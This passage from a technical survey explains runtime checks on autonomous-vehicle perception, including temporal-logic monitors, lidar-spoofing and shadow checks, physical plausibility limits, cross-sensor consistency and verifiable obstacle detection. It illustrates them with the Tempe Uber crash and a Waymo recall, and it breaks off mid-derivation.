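The rule "Objects must not flicker" is too vague for a program to test because it doesn't specify how confident the detector must be, which part of the image counts or how many frames matter. Temporal logic makes such rules exact by adding operators such as "always", "until" and "previous" to ordinary logic. Its standard forms describe a fixed number of signals, but an object list changes length from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses an extended form that can refer to every object in a frame, compare identities and calculate with bounding boxes. The tool tests the rules while the system runs.

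Take the requirement that a confidently detected object must not come out of nowhere in the middle of the image. With the conditions on the image margins shortened to "inside", the formula is:

φ₁ = ∀ id₁. [ (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁)) ⇒ previous ( ∃ id₂. [ id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7 ] ) ]

Under this rule, every object in the current frame that has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the image must also appear in the previous frame, with the same identity and a confidence above 0.7. For example, if track 17 is well inside the image and has a confidence of 0.93 now but had 0.64 one frame ago, it violates the rule, even though the detector found it in both frames.

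φ₁ starts from the objects in the current frame, so it does not fire when an object vanishes, only when the object returns. To catch the disappearance at once, the rule would have to start from the objects in the previous frame and require each of them to exist in the current one. φ₁ also fires on a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because it doesn't check whether anything blocked the view.

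A second formula is supposed to require that each box overlap the same object's previous box by at least 30% of its area. As printed, it requires only that the previous frame contain some object for which, if the identities match, the boxes overlap. Any object with a different identity meets this condition, because the "if" part is false. The formula can therefore hold even when a box jumps, provided the previous frame contained a second object. Replacing "if … then" with "and", as in φ₁, would fix it. Exact notation makes such errors possible to find, though it doesn't prevent them.

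Balakrishnan and colleagues connected the tool to CARLA, a driving simulator, and monitored a standard detector and tracker in two scenes: a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset, and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. They added up to ten other vehicles and measured the computing time per frame. Checking φ₁ took 7 microseconds with an average of two objects, 14 with five and 540 with ten. Even 540 microseconds is a small part of the 100 milliseconds between frames, but the steep rise could matter at a busy junction. The tests measured only speed, so they don't show how many errors the formulas catch or how often they raise false alarms.

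### Comparing detections with predicted motion

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, did measure detection. They considered an attacker who sends false laser returns to a car's lidar so that the detector reports a ghost object 5 to 8 m ahead. Their check, 3D-TC2, works as follows:

1. A second network, MotionNet, takes the previous 20 lidar frames and predicts the current scene as a grid seen from above. Each cell gets a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background.
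2. The detector processes the current frame as usual and outputs its boxes.
3. The software projects each box onto the grid and finds the most common class among the cells inside it.
4. If that class differs from the detector's, the check fires. A ghost that has just appeared has no history, so most cells under its box should be background.

The researchers inserted one fake object into each of 362 nuScenes frames and repeated the test with three kinds of object and two detectors.

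| Fake object | Detector | Fakes the detector reported | Of these, caught by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PointPillars | 353 | 348 (98.6%) |
| Car | SECOND | 349 | 343 (98.3%) |
| Pedestrian | PointPillars | 325 | 185 (56.9%) |
| Pedestrian | SECOND | 158 | 75 (47.5%) |
| Cyclist | PointPillars | 341 | 324 (95.0%) |
| Cyclist | SECOND | 343 | 157 (45.8%) |

The check works well for cars and poorly for pedestrians, whom MotionNet classifies correctly only about 77% of the time. The 95% for cyclists is probably misleading, because MotionNet recognises only about 19% of them. In unmanipulated frames, it labelled only 12 of the 989 cells inside PointPillars' boxes for nearby cyclists as cyclist. A check that requires this label would probably flag most real cyclists too. You et al. give no separate false-alarm rate for real objects.

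The system handles about 41 frames a second with PointPillars, since the detector and MotionNet run in parallel and the comparison adds 5 milliseconds. With SECOND, which takes 50 milliseconds per frame, the same calculation gives about 18 frames a second.

All the fakes lasted a single frame. An attacker who maintains a ghost for longer gives it a history across frames, and the researchers left such attacks for later work. They also expect the check to fail if an attacker hides a real object from the start, because an object that is never detected causes no inconsistency between frames.

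### What a temporal check could have done in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe involved consistent detection and inconsistent classification. The NTSB reconstructed what the Uber system made of the woman crossing the road:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
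| 3.8 to 2.7 | several changes between vehicle and unknown | stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's way |

The system treated her as a new object each time it changed her class, so a class-change check would have had to link the entries by position rather than by the system's own object identities. With those links, a rule that allows at most two class changes in two seconds would have fired about 3.8 seconds before impact, when her class changed for the third time.

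A check on the predicted path could have fired slightly earlier. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the system predicted that she would stay where she was. The lane widths and times in the investigators' report imply that she walked at roughly 1.6 m/s, so she moved about 1.6 m in that second. With σ = 0.5 m, comparing her position with the prediction from one second before gives a d² of about 10, well above the threshold of 6.63. The gate in the earlier example would have accepted her movement, as it accepted the slow drift, because at ten frames a second she moved only about 0.16 m per frame.

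Either alarm would have come in time for the car to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² per second. Under these limits the car, travelling at about 20 m/s, needed some 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. At 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was about 72 m away, and even braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 67 m.

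The alarm would have helped only if it had led to the right response. A warning would have depended on the operator, who was looking at her phone, and the system gave no audible alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking hard at every change of class would cause many false alarms, which Uber was already worried about. Slowing gently while the class remained unsettled would have caused little disruption if the object had turned out to be harmless. Even late braking might have saved the pedestrian. Volvo simulated its emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With ideal sensors, the system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear.

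The more direct remedy was to keep the tracking history when the class changed, and Uber did this after the crash. It also removed the one-second pause before emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software could also predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

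## Checks against geometry, motion limits and sensor physics

A tracker compares each object with its own past, so it misses an error that was present from the first frame. Checks based on knowledge of physical objects and sensors can catch some of these errors in a single frame. People and cars come in a limited range of sizes, stand on the ground, cannot pass through each other and block light. Two or more frames also allow checks against limits on speed, acceleration and turning.

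### Size

A camera image links an object's size to its distance:

real height = height in the image · distance / focal length

The image height and the focal length are both in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the network reports a pedestrian 40 m away in a box 85 pixels high. The person would have to be 85 · 40 / 1,000 = 3.4 m tall, so the distance, the class or the box is wrong. If the person is 1.7 m tall, the true distance is 20 m, and a car at 12 m/s will get there 1.7 seconds earlier than the reported distance implies. But the object could be a lorry, or the box could include a signpost behind the person.

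The check can miss smaller errors. With limits of 0.9 m and 2.2 m, to allow for children and tall adults, the 85-pixel box passes at any reported distance from 10.6 to 25.9 m. The network could therefore place the person almost 6 m too far away without triggering an alarm. The lower limit can also flag a correct detection, because a parked car may hide the person's legs and leave only 0.85 m visible. If the network estimated the distance by assuming a typical height, the check is circular and the implied height always looks normal.

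Fixed limits don't account for how common each size is. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) used existing labels to learn how likely each box volume and speed is for each class. Their system scores a track by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. In their example, a lorry has box volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ in two frames and a speed of 2 m/s. The likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, so the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17. A score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other tracks, and a network's lowest-scoring tracks are the most suspect.

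The researchers tested this on five scenes from a public driving dataset, after removing the errors that three hand-written assertions had already found. Of the ten most suspect candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they picked boxes with borderline confidence. The detector had assigned confidence as high as 95% to some of these errors. However, the system only ranks candidates for human auditors, without setting a score below which to raise an alarm, as a check in a moving car must.

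### Contact with the ground and shape

A car that floats in the air is implausible whatever its size. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, fit a plane to the lidar points on the road and compute two penalties for each reported car:

height penalty = (z − h/2 − g)²

tilt penalty = (1 − cos φ)²

Here z is the height of the box's centre, h the box's height, g the ground level there and φ the angle between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the ground. Both penalties are zero for a car standing squarely on the road. The software rejects a box when the penalty exceeds 0.5. If that threshold applies to each penalty separately, a box can sit 0.7 m above the road or tilt by 73° and still pass.

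The height limit needs some tolerance because roads are not flat. If the road climbs 2° more steeply than the fitted plane, a car 30 m away stands about 1 m above the plane, and even this loose check rejects it. Vivekanandan and colleagues tested only cars up to 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side.

Boxes that pass go on to a shape test. The software takes an average car shape, then moves and deforms it until it fits the lidar points in the box and the car's outline in the camera image. It then repeats the fit with much more weight on ground contact. This changes little for a real car, but if the network has classified a lorry as a car, the match with the lidar points should get worse.

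This filter clearly raised the average precision of a camera-based detector on KITTI, a public driving dataset from Karlsruhe, but it also rejected some real cars whose lidar points were distorted by noise or movement. Each object took 680 milliseconds on a desktop processor without parallel computing, so ten cars would take almost seven seconds. The researchers chose the filter's threshold using artificial errors, including boxes lifted off the ground, which a ground-contact test is bound to catch.

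### Overlap and occlusion

Two solid bodies cannot occupy the same space, but their boxes can overlap even when both are correct, as when somebody leans into a car or a car stands on a transporter. Small position errors also cause overlaps. If two parked cars are 0.5 m apart and the network shifts each of them 0.3 m towards the other, their boxes overlap by 0.1 m. An overlap rule therefore needs a minimum depth and exceptions for certain pairs of classes. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a person's box and a lorry's box largely coincide, so there is probably an error, but the overlap alone is not enough to tell which box is wrong.

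Solid bodies also block laser light, so a real object leaves an empty region behind it in the lidar data, much like a shadow. If the lidar is at height H and an object of height h is at distance d, the length of this shadow is:

shadow length = d · h / (H − h)

With a lidar 2 m above the road, a car 1.5 m high at a distance of 10 m leaves a shadow 30 m long. If many lidar points fall in that shadow, the car may be a ghost.

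In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) looked for these shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes. They found one for 597 of 607 labelled objects (98.3%), but for only 41 of 45 pedestrians (91.1%). Some objects stood directly in front of others, such as a person in front of a vehicle, so the researchers couldn't tell which object cast the shadow. A rule that rejects every object without a clear shadow would have rejected four real pedestrians.

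Their system scores the points in the shadow region instead, then uses a trained classifier on suspicious cases. It identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. The researchers put its effective range at 10 m. Beyond that, the lidar measures so few points on the ground that an attacker who fakes an object with 200 laser returns could also fake a convincing shadow.

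Shadows can also reveal missed objects. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes searching for these empty regions first, then checking whether a reported object explains each one. An unexplained shadow suggests that the detector has missed something. Unlike a temporal check, this works even if the detector has never reported the object.

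### Limits on speed, acceleration and turning

The tracker reports speed directly, but software usually has to compute acceleration, which makes an acceleration limit sensitive to noise. Suppose the tracker assumes constant velocity and the object appears at a distance r from its predicted position after a time Δt. The implied acceleration is:

a = 2r / Δt²

*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to penalise matches between detections and tracks that exceed an acceleration limit for the object's class. At ten frames a second, a position error of 5 cm implies an acceleration of 10 m/s², about as much as a car's hardest braking, compared with 0.4 m/s² at two frames a second. At high frame rates, the limit therefore needs a generous margin, or the positions need to be smoothed over several frames.

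The tracker also rejects a match if the object would have to jump too far sideways. The researchers had set this limit in metres and tuned it at ten frames a second. On nuScenes, which has labels at two frames a second, objects move five times as far between frames, and the tracker rejected valid matches. It scored 8.5 to 9.8 points lower than the system it was built on, which scored 74. The loss disappeared when the researchers measured the jump from the predicted position and made the limit proportional to the distance covered per frame. They call the frame rate only the probable cause because they did not vary it on the same data.

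Tyre grip limits how fast a car can turn at a given speed. If the tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², a car moving at v m/s can turn at most 8 / v radians per second, which is 31° per second at 15 m/s. A reported heading that changes by 20° in a tenth of a second at that speed is therefore wrong. Pedestrians can turn on the spot, so there is hardly any useful limit on how fast their heading can change.

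Motion limits don't catch ghosts on fixed structures such as walls, because these ghosts don't move. Ahuja and colleagues remove them by comparing each track's class with the labels that a second network gives to the lidar points inside the box. They average this comparison over the whole life of the track, so the method works only on recordings.

### A lightweight monitor from 2021

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) combined motion limits with a simple lidar test. The Intel team wanted a monitor that could run on processors certified for safety functions. Its previous design needed too much computing power for these.

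The lidar part divides a 100 × 100 m area around the car into cells, normally 0.5 m wide, and marks those that contain points from obstacles. A reported object with no marked cell is probably a false detection. A marked cell outside every reported object suggests that the network has missed an object or placed one too far away. If the network places an object too close, its box may still cover the points and pass the check. Buerkle and colleagues consider this less dangerous because the car will drive more cautiously.

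The motion part uses two successive reports of the same object. It computes the object's acceleration and turn rate, and compares the acceleration with a limit of 7 m/s² in either direction and the turn rate with a limit of 90° in 0.2 seconds. It also predicts the object's position and measures how far the reported position is from the prediction. All three tests allow a margin for measurement uncertainty.

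For the main tests, the researchers inserted errors into correct object lists from two scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. One scene had pedestrians crossing a residential street, and the other had pedestrians and vehicles at a city junction.

| Inserted error | Lidar part | Motion part |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position error, away from the car | catches over 90% from 0.7 m, or from 0.4 m with 0.2 m cells | cannot detect it |
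| Brief position error | similar, but at most about 90% at the junction | catches over 95% above 0.4 m when errors are rare |
| Constant speed error | cannot detect it | reliable only above 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | cannot detect it | reliable above 2 m/s |

The team aimed to catch position errors of 1 m and speed errors of 3 m/s, and missed this target only for constant speed errors. A reported speed that is always 3 m/s too high adds no false acceleration, and after a tenth of a second the predicted position is only 0.3 m off, which is within the margin.

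The lidar part raised no false alarms until the position noise reached about 0.3 m, and the motion part's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If that rate applies to each object in each frame, a car tracking 20 objects at ten frames a second could get up to one false alarm a second. The two parts together took about 30 milliseconds on a low-power Atom processor.

The lidar part did about as well on real lidar data from nuScenes, where it caught around 90% of the larger constant position errors. It missed the rest mainly because something hid the objects from the lidar. In all these tests the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a real network's errors can be harder to catch. For example, if a network mistakes part of a wall for a parked car, the false car's box contains lidar points and doesn't move, so both parts accept it.

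### Simulating what the radar should have measured

A more demanding check calculates what the sensor would have measured if the network's output were correct. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies this check to the heading of nearby vehicles. For a car moving at 12 m/s, a 5° heading error puts the predicted position about 2 m too far to one side after two seconds. The method uses a single radar frame because the study concerns the moments before a crash, when there may be no time to build up a track.

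A neural network first reports a box with a position, size and heading. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the box into cells of 10 × 10 cm and examines the outer 30 cm on each side, roughly as deep as radar waves penetrate a vehicle.
2. It works out which sides face the radar.
3. It predicts how strong the reflection from each cell should be. Strength falls with the fourth power of the distance and also depends on the angle of the surface and on whether the cell belongs to a wheel or the body.
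4. It predicts how many radar points each cell should produce. Wheels produce extra points because parts of a rolling tyre move at anything from zero to twice the car's speed, and the radar separates reflections by speed.
5. It compares the prediction with the measured points in three respects: their position relative to the sides, their number in each cell and the strength of the reflections.
6. It repeats all this for 21 rotations of the box, from −10° to +10° in steps of 1°, and adds the best-fitting rotation to the network's heading.

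Step 5 uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Imagine each distribution as piles of sand along one side of the car. The distance is the smallest total of sand moved multiplied by how far it moves. For cells of width w in a row:

W = w · Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Pᵢ is the predicted share of points in all cells up to and including cell i, and Qᵢ is the measured share. If the model predicts all the points in the first cell and the radar measures them in the second, W is 10 cm. If the radar measures them in the fourth, W is 30 cm. Comparing each cell separately would give both cases the same error.

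The method scales both distributions to sum to 1 before comparing them, so it tests where the points lie but not whether there are too few of them overall. It then rescales each of the three distances so that the best of the 21 rotations scores 0 and the worst scores 1, and adds the three scores. In one frame, the network's heading scored about 1.7 out of a possible 3, and all three distances were lowest at a rotation of about 6°.

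The researchers applied the correction to 1,192 real radar frames that they had not used in developing the model:

| Heading error | Network alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Median | 2.24° | 1.84° |
| 95th percentile | 11.16° | 9.37° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

The mean error fell by 19%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the significance test treats every frame as independent. Each measurement run had about 120 frames, so the test data probably come from only about ten runs. All runs used the same car in an indoor hall and a stationary radar with a maximum range of 25 m. Engert and colleagues also tuned several values to their sensor.

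Even when given the true heading in 7,324 other frames, the method rotated the box by 3.35° on average, almost as much as the network's mean error in the test. It must therefore make some good headings worse, and much of the gain probably comes from frames with large errors. Errors above 10° lie beyond the search range, so the method can reduce them but not remove them, and it cannot correct a reversed heading.

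The study presents this as a plausibility assessment, but the tested version corrects every frame and never raises an alarm, and the study reports no false-alarm rate. The score could not serve as an alarm without changes, because after rescaling the best rotation gets a good score even if no rotation fits. Even a box around a ghost object would receive a "best" heading. An alarm would need the distances before rescaling and a threshold tested on correct headings.

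### Checking for the expected parts

A pedestrian should have a head and legs, and a car should have wheels. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, check for such parts with a second, smaller neural network that examines the image inside each reported box. It first scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. It then uses only these scores to choose a class. The check flags the detection if this class differs from the detector's.

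The second network can fail too, particularly in unfamiliar weather. Keser and colleagues therefore filtered its input images to remove colour and keep edges. In images with artificial fog, the network recognised 84.7% of people with the filter and 34.6% without it. In clear images, the filter lowered the recognition rate by about two percentage points.

They tested the check on errors that the SqueezeDet detector made on KITTI images. Here a report counts as false if it marks an object where none exists or if its box overlaps a real object too little.

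| Reported class | Fine-tuned on the detector's errors | Alarms that were right | False reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | no | 96% | 7% |
| Car | yes | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrian | no | 83% | 1% |
| Pedestrian | yes | 72% | 95% |

Without fine-tuning, the check catches hardly anything. Fine-tuning makes it far better, but it then relies less on general knowledge about people and cars, because it has learned from this particular detector's mistakes. The researchers also split the images at random, which can put similar scenes in both the training and test halves and make the result look better than it is.

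Occlusion is the main difficulty. A box that contains only half a person is correct if a car hides the other half but wrong if the network misplaced the box, and the two cases can look alike inside the box. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, adds that such a checker cannot find missed objects. The size, ground-contact and radar checks cannot find them either.

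### How tight a limit can be

Even a limit that correct reports rarely exceed can cause frequent false alarms. If one in 100,000 correct speed reports exceeds it, a car that makes 200 tests a second gets about seven false alarms an hour. These alarms will tend to come in emergencies, when correct reports matter most for planning.

The acceleration limit of 7 m/s² used by Buerkle and colleagues would flag real emergency stops if it had no margin for measurement error, because a car can brake harder than that on a dry road. If each speed measurement is uncertain by 1 m/s, the margin at ten frames a second is √2 · 1 / 0.1 ≈ 14 m/s², and the check fires only above 21 m/s². It then accepts emergency stops, but it also misses a false drop in speed of 2 m/s between two frames. With a sensor that is uncertain by only 0.2 m/s, the check would fire at just under 10 m/s². It would catch smaller errors,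 but the hardest real braking would come close to triggering it, so whoever installs the better sensor may have to raise the basic limit.

Ahuja and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on recordings. Their software fills gaps in a track unless the filled section would require an impossible acceleration. When they switched this test off, broken tracks fell from 132 to 114, but swapped identities rose from 31 to 36. The test had prevented some wrong connections but left more gaps. They kept it because a wrong box makes more work for a human labeller than a missing one. In a moving car, failing to detect a pedestrian may be the worse error.

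Some real objects violate expectations by a wide margin. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured, and neither Waymo car had passengers.

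*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, covers 444 vehicles and describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes this prediction to the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the towed pickup and the tow truck. Neither document describes a failed plausibility check or indicates that the software mistook the pickup for a ghost object.

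The pickup still shows how such a check could go wrong. A natural rule is that a moving vehicle points along its direction of travel, or exactly the opposite way when it reverses. The pickup did neither, so the rule would have flagged a correct report. Correcting the heading automatically could have been worse. The tracker by Ahuja and colleagues, for example, estimates a moving object's heading from its path because that is usually more reliable than the orientation of the box. For a vehicle towed at an angle, this would tend to replace a correct heading with a wrong one. Engineers could exempt vehicles that closely follow another at the same speed, but the check would then also miss a wrong heading on any car in a slow queue.

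## Checks between sensors

Most of the checks described so far test entries in the object list, so they cannot find a pedestrian the network never reported. A second sensor can reveal such a miss, because a pedestrian in view of both the lidar and the camera should appear in both sensors' object lists. If only one list contains the pedestrian, at least one detector is wrong.

### Comparing two object lists

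In the example from the first section, the lidar detector placed the pedestrian 30.1 m ahead and 4.1 m to the right, and the camera detector placed her 31.8 m ahead and 4.3 m to the right. To test whether these reports agree, software goes through five steps:

1. It shifts both lists to the same moment, using each object's velocity and the car's own motion. If the image is 40 milliseconds older than the lidar scan, a car at 12 m/s has moved 0.48 m in between.
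2. It converts both lists to coordinates fixed to the car. For this it needs the calibration, which is the exact position and orientation of each sensor.
3. It restricts the comparison to the region that both sensors can see at that moment.
4. It matches the objects in the two lists, much as a tracker matches detections to tracks.
5. It looks for conflicts. An object without a partner is a conflict about existence. For matched pairs, the software compares position and class.

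The position test can use the same normalised distance as a tracker's gate. Suppose two reports differ by 1.7 m in distance and 0.2 m sideways, and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.5 m in distance and 0.3 m sideways, because a camera measures direction much better than distance. Then d² = (1.7 / 1.5)² + (0.2 / 0.3)² ≈ 1.7, far below the 99% limit of 9.21, so the two reports agree. A difference of 1.7 m sideways would give a d² of about 32 and fail the test. In the class test, "unknown" does not contradict "pedestrian", but "vehicle" does.

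Finding out which sensor is wrong takes further comparisons, which engineers can organise in a diagnostic graph.

The second sensor can be of the same type as the first. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) looked for disagreements between the left and right cameras of a stereo pair and between successive frames. A classifier they trained only on synthetic images then picked out detector errors in the KITTI driving data with an average precision of 0.94. But two cameras side by side are exposed to the same glare and rain, and a detector that fails to recognise an unusual vehicle in one image will probably fail in the other too.

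### Why correct detectors can seem to disagree

A small calibration error matters most for distant objects. If the camera points 1° further to the left than the software assumes, every lidar box lands about 17 pixels off in an image with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide is 60 pixels wide at 10 m, so the lidar box and the camera box still overlap well. At 50 m she is only 12 pixels wide, and the boxes don't touch. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) shows lidar points displaced in a camera image and trains a model to predict the correction. A monitor can also recognise a calibration error because it shifts all objects the same way, whereas a detector error usually affects only one.

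Clock errors can make a moving object appear in two places, and they also displace stationary objects when the car turns. If the car turns at 30° per second, an uncorrected delay of 50 milliseconds rotates one sensor's view by 1.5°, which shifts an object 40 m away by about 1 m. *Cross Modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring* (2021) shows an example in which poor synchronisation separates the camera and lidar boxes of a single object.

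The region that both sensors can see also changes from moment to moment. For example, a lidar on the roof can see over a parked car that blocks the view of a lower camera. The border of the compared region can cause false alarms. If the comparison covers the first 20 m and the lidar places a pedestrian at 19.8 m but the camera places her at 20.5 m, the software keeps the lidar's entry and discards the camera's. The lidar's entry then has no match, although the two positions differ by only 0.7 m. Matching the objects before applying the border avoids this false alarm.

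### How fusion can hide a conflict

Sensor fusion also combines reports from several sensors, but it does so to produce one best estimate. Suppose the lidar reports a car at 20 m and the camera reports it at 24 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Weighted averaging puts the car at 22 m with a standard deviation of 0.35 m, so the result appears more certain than either report. A consistency check on the same reports gives a d² of 32 and flags the disagreement. The check therefore has to use the separate lists before fusion merges them.

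Networks that fuse raw sensor data can also hide faults by learning to depend on one sensor. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that the fusion methods of the time inevitably failed when the lidar malfunctioned, even though the camera still worked.

Some methods lie between checking and fusion. *VaLID* (2024) uses camera detections to decide which lidar detections to keep, and on KITTI it removed 63.9% of the false ones on average. Since it only accepts or rejects lidar boxes, it cannot add a pedestrian the lidar detector missed.

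### Two camera-lidar monitors

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor to check that at least two sensor sources consistently detect every object in the car's region of interest. The monitor computes this region from inputs including the car's speed, steering angle and size, and removes lidar and camera objects outside it. It then compares each remaining lidar object with each remaining camera object by class, distance, width and height. Two objects match if all differences are below their thresholds. The thresholds come from a hazard analysis, but the paper doesn't give their values.

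The two sensors deliver data at different rates, so one sensor's detection of an object may arrive later than the other's. The monitor therefore allows a set time for a match. In the published algorithm, the result is "inconsistent" if an object still has no match when the time limit passes. This wait also delays the alarm. With a limit of half a second, for example, a car at 12 m/s would travel 6 m before the monitor reported that the camera had missed a pedestrian.

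The matching rule also has gaps. The attributes in the paper don't include direction, so a pedestrian on the left could match one on the right at the same distance. The algorithm also doesn't limit an object to one partner, so if two people stand together and the camera detects only one, both could match that detection. Two empty lists count as consistent, so the monitor doesn't flag a pedestrian whom both detectors miss.

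The team tried the monitor on a stationary model car at a scale of 1:8:

| Object | In the region of interest | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden dummy | no | lidar camera only | consistent |
| Wooden dummy | yes | lidar camera only | inconsistent |
| Traffic light | yes | both | consistent |

All three results are correct, but they show only that the program works as designed. Three static scenes are too few to give a detection or false-alarm rate, and none contained a wrong position or class. The two channels were also less independent than the requirement suggests. Both used a YOLO Nano neural network, and the distances in both lists came from the lidar camera, so an error in its distance measurement could make both lists wrong by the same amount.

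Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, designed a broader check, called LIFE, to detect attacks on a car's sensors. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes three parts:

- LIFE matches the objects that the camera and the lidar detect in front of the car.
- It compares distinctive points in the camera images with a depth image made from the lidar data. This part does not depend on either detector recognising an object.
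- It uses machine learning to predict sensor values and compares them with the values that arrive.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Attack Detection and Prevention* (2022), LIFE is meant to detect false lidar returns, a blinded camera, missed and ghost objects, a rotated sensor and wrong lidar distances. The survey rates LIFE's results on KITTI as average, and *Navigating Threats* notes that Liu and Park tested it only against simple attacks.

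*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) gives more specific figures for a different use. It rebuilt LIFE for cars that send each other lidar data, where an attacker can insert false objects into the data it sends. The receiving car compared this data with its own camera images. The object-matching part of LIFE detected about 80% of the attacks but also raised an alarm in 26% of the harmless cases, mostly because one of the two detectors had made a mistake, as often happens with distant objects. If one case in a thousand were an attack, only 0.3% of the alarms would be right. LIFE might do better on a single car, which is what Liu and Park designed it for, but each learned component in a monitor adds its own errors.

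### A lidar algorithm with a guarantee

A monitor can avoid these extra errors if its algorithm is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for such an algorithm that could reliably detect whether an obstacle exists. They had reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In the other three, a driver assistance system failed to detect a lorry, a crash cushion and a white semi-trailer.

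They first reduced the task to what a car needs to know to avoid a collision, which is how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks. The obstacle's class doesn't matter, and its height matters only if the car could pass underneath. Only overestimates of distance need a strict limit, because they are dangerous, whereas underestimates make the car overcautious.

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, separates obstacles from the road. It goes through each vertical column of lidar points from the bottom up and assumes that the lowest point is on the road. Then it computes the slope of the line from each point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10°, it treats the new point and all those above it as part of an obstacle.

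Suppose a lidar is 2.3 m above the road, its beams are 1.3° apart, and an obstacle stands 20 m away. One beam hits the road at 18 m, and the next hits the obstacle 0.2 m above the ground. The line between these two points rises at only 6°, so the algorithm still counts the second point as road. The third beam is 0.7 m above the ground when it reaches the obstacle's position. If the obstacle is 0.75 m tall, this beam hits it directly above the previous point, the slope jumps to 90° and the algorithm detects the obstacle. If the obstacle is 0.5 m tall, the beam passes over it and the algorithm misses it.

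Since the beams spread out, an obstacle generally has to be taller to be detectable further away. The exact minimum height moves up and down with distance because the beams are discrete. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew a straight line that never falls below it. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar's beam angles, its mounting height and the 10° threshold. The researchers extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, hills, measurement noise and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as cars.

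The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something within range returns a measurable echo, which fog, dust or a very reflective, absorbent or transparent surface can prevent. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the minimum width is less than 20 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must reach the road in front of the obstacle. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road, not the program's further steps that group points and filter noise.

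### From detection to a safe speed

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-layer driving system based on this guarantee. The mission layer is an ordinary driving system that uses neural networks, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0. The safety layer runs Depth Clustering and can override the mission layer. The design follows the Simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one endangers the system.

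The safety layer needs to stop the car within the distance D at which it is certain to detect an obstacle, less a safety margin. If the system takes L seconds to react and then brakes at a m/s², a car travelling at v m/s needs vL + v²/(2a) metres to stop. Setting this equal to D gives the highest safe speed:

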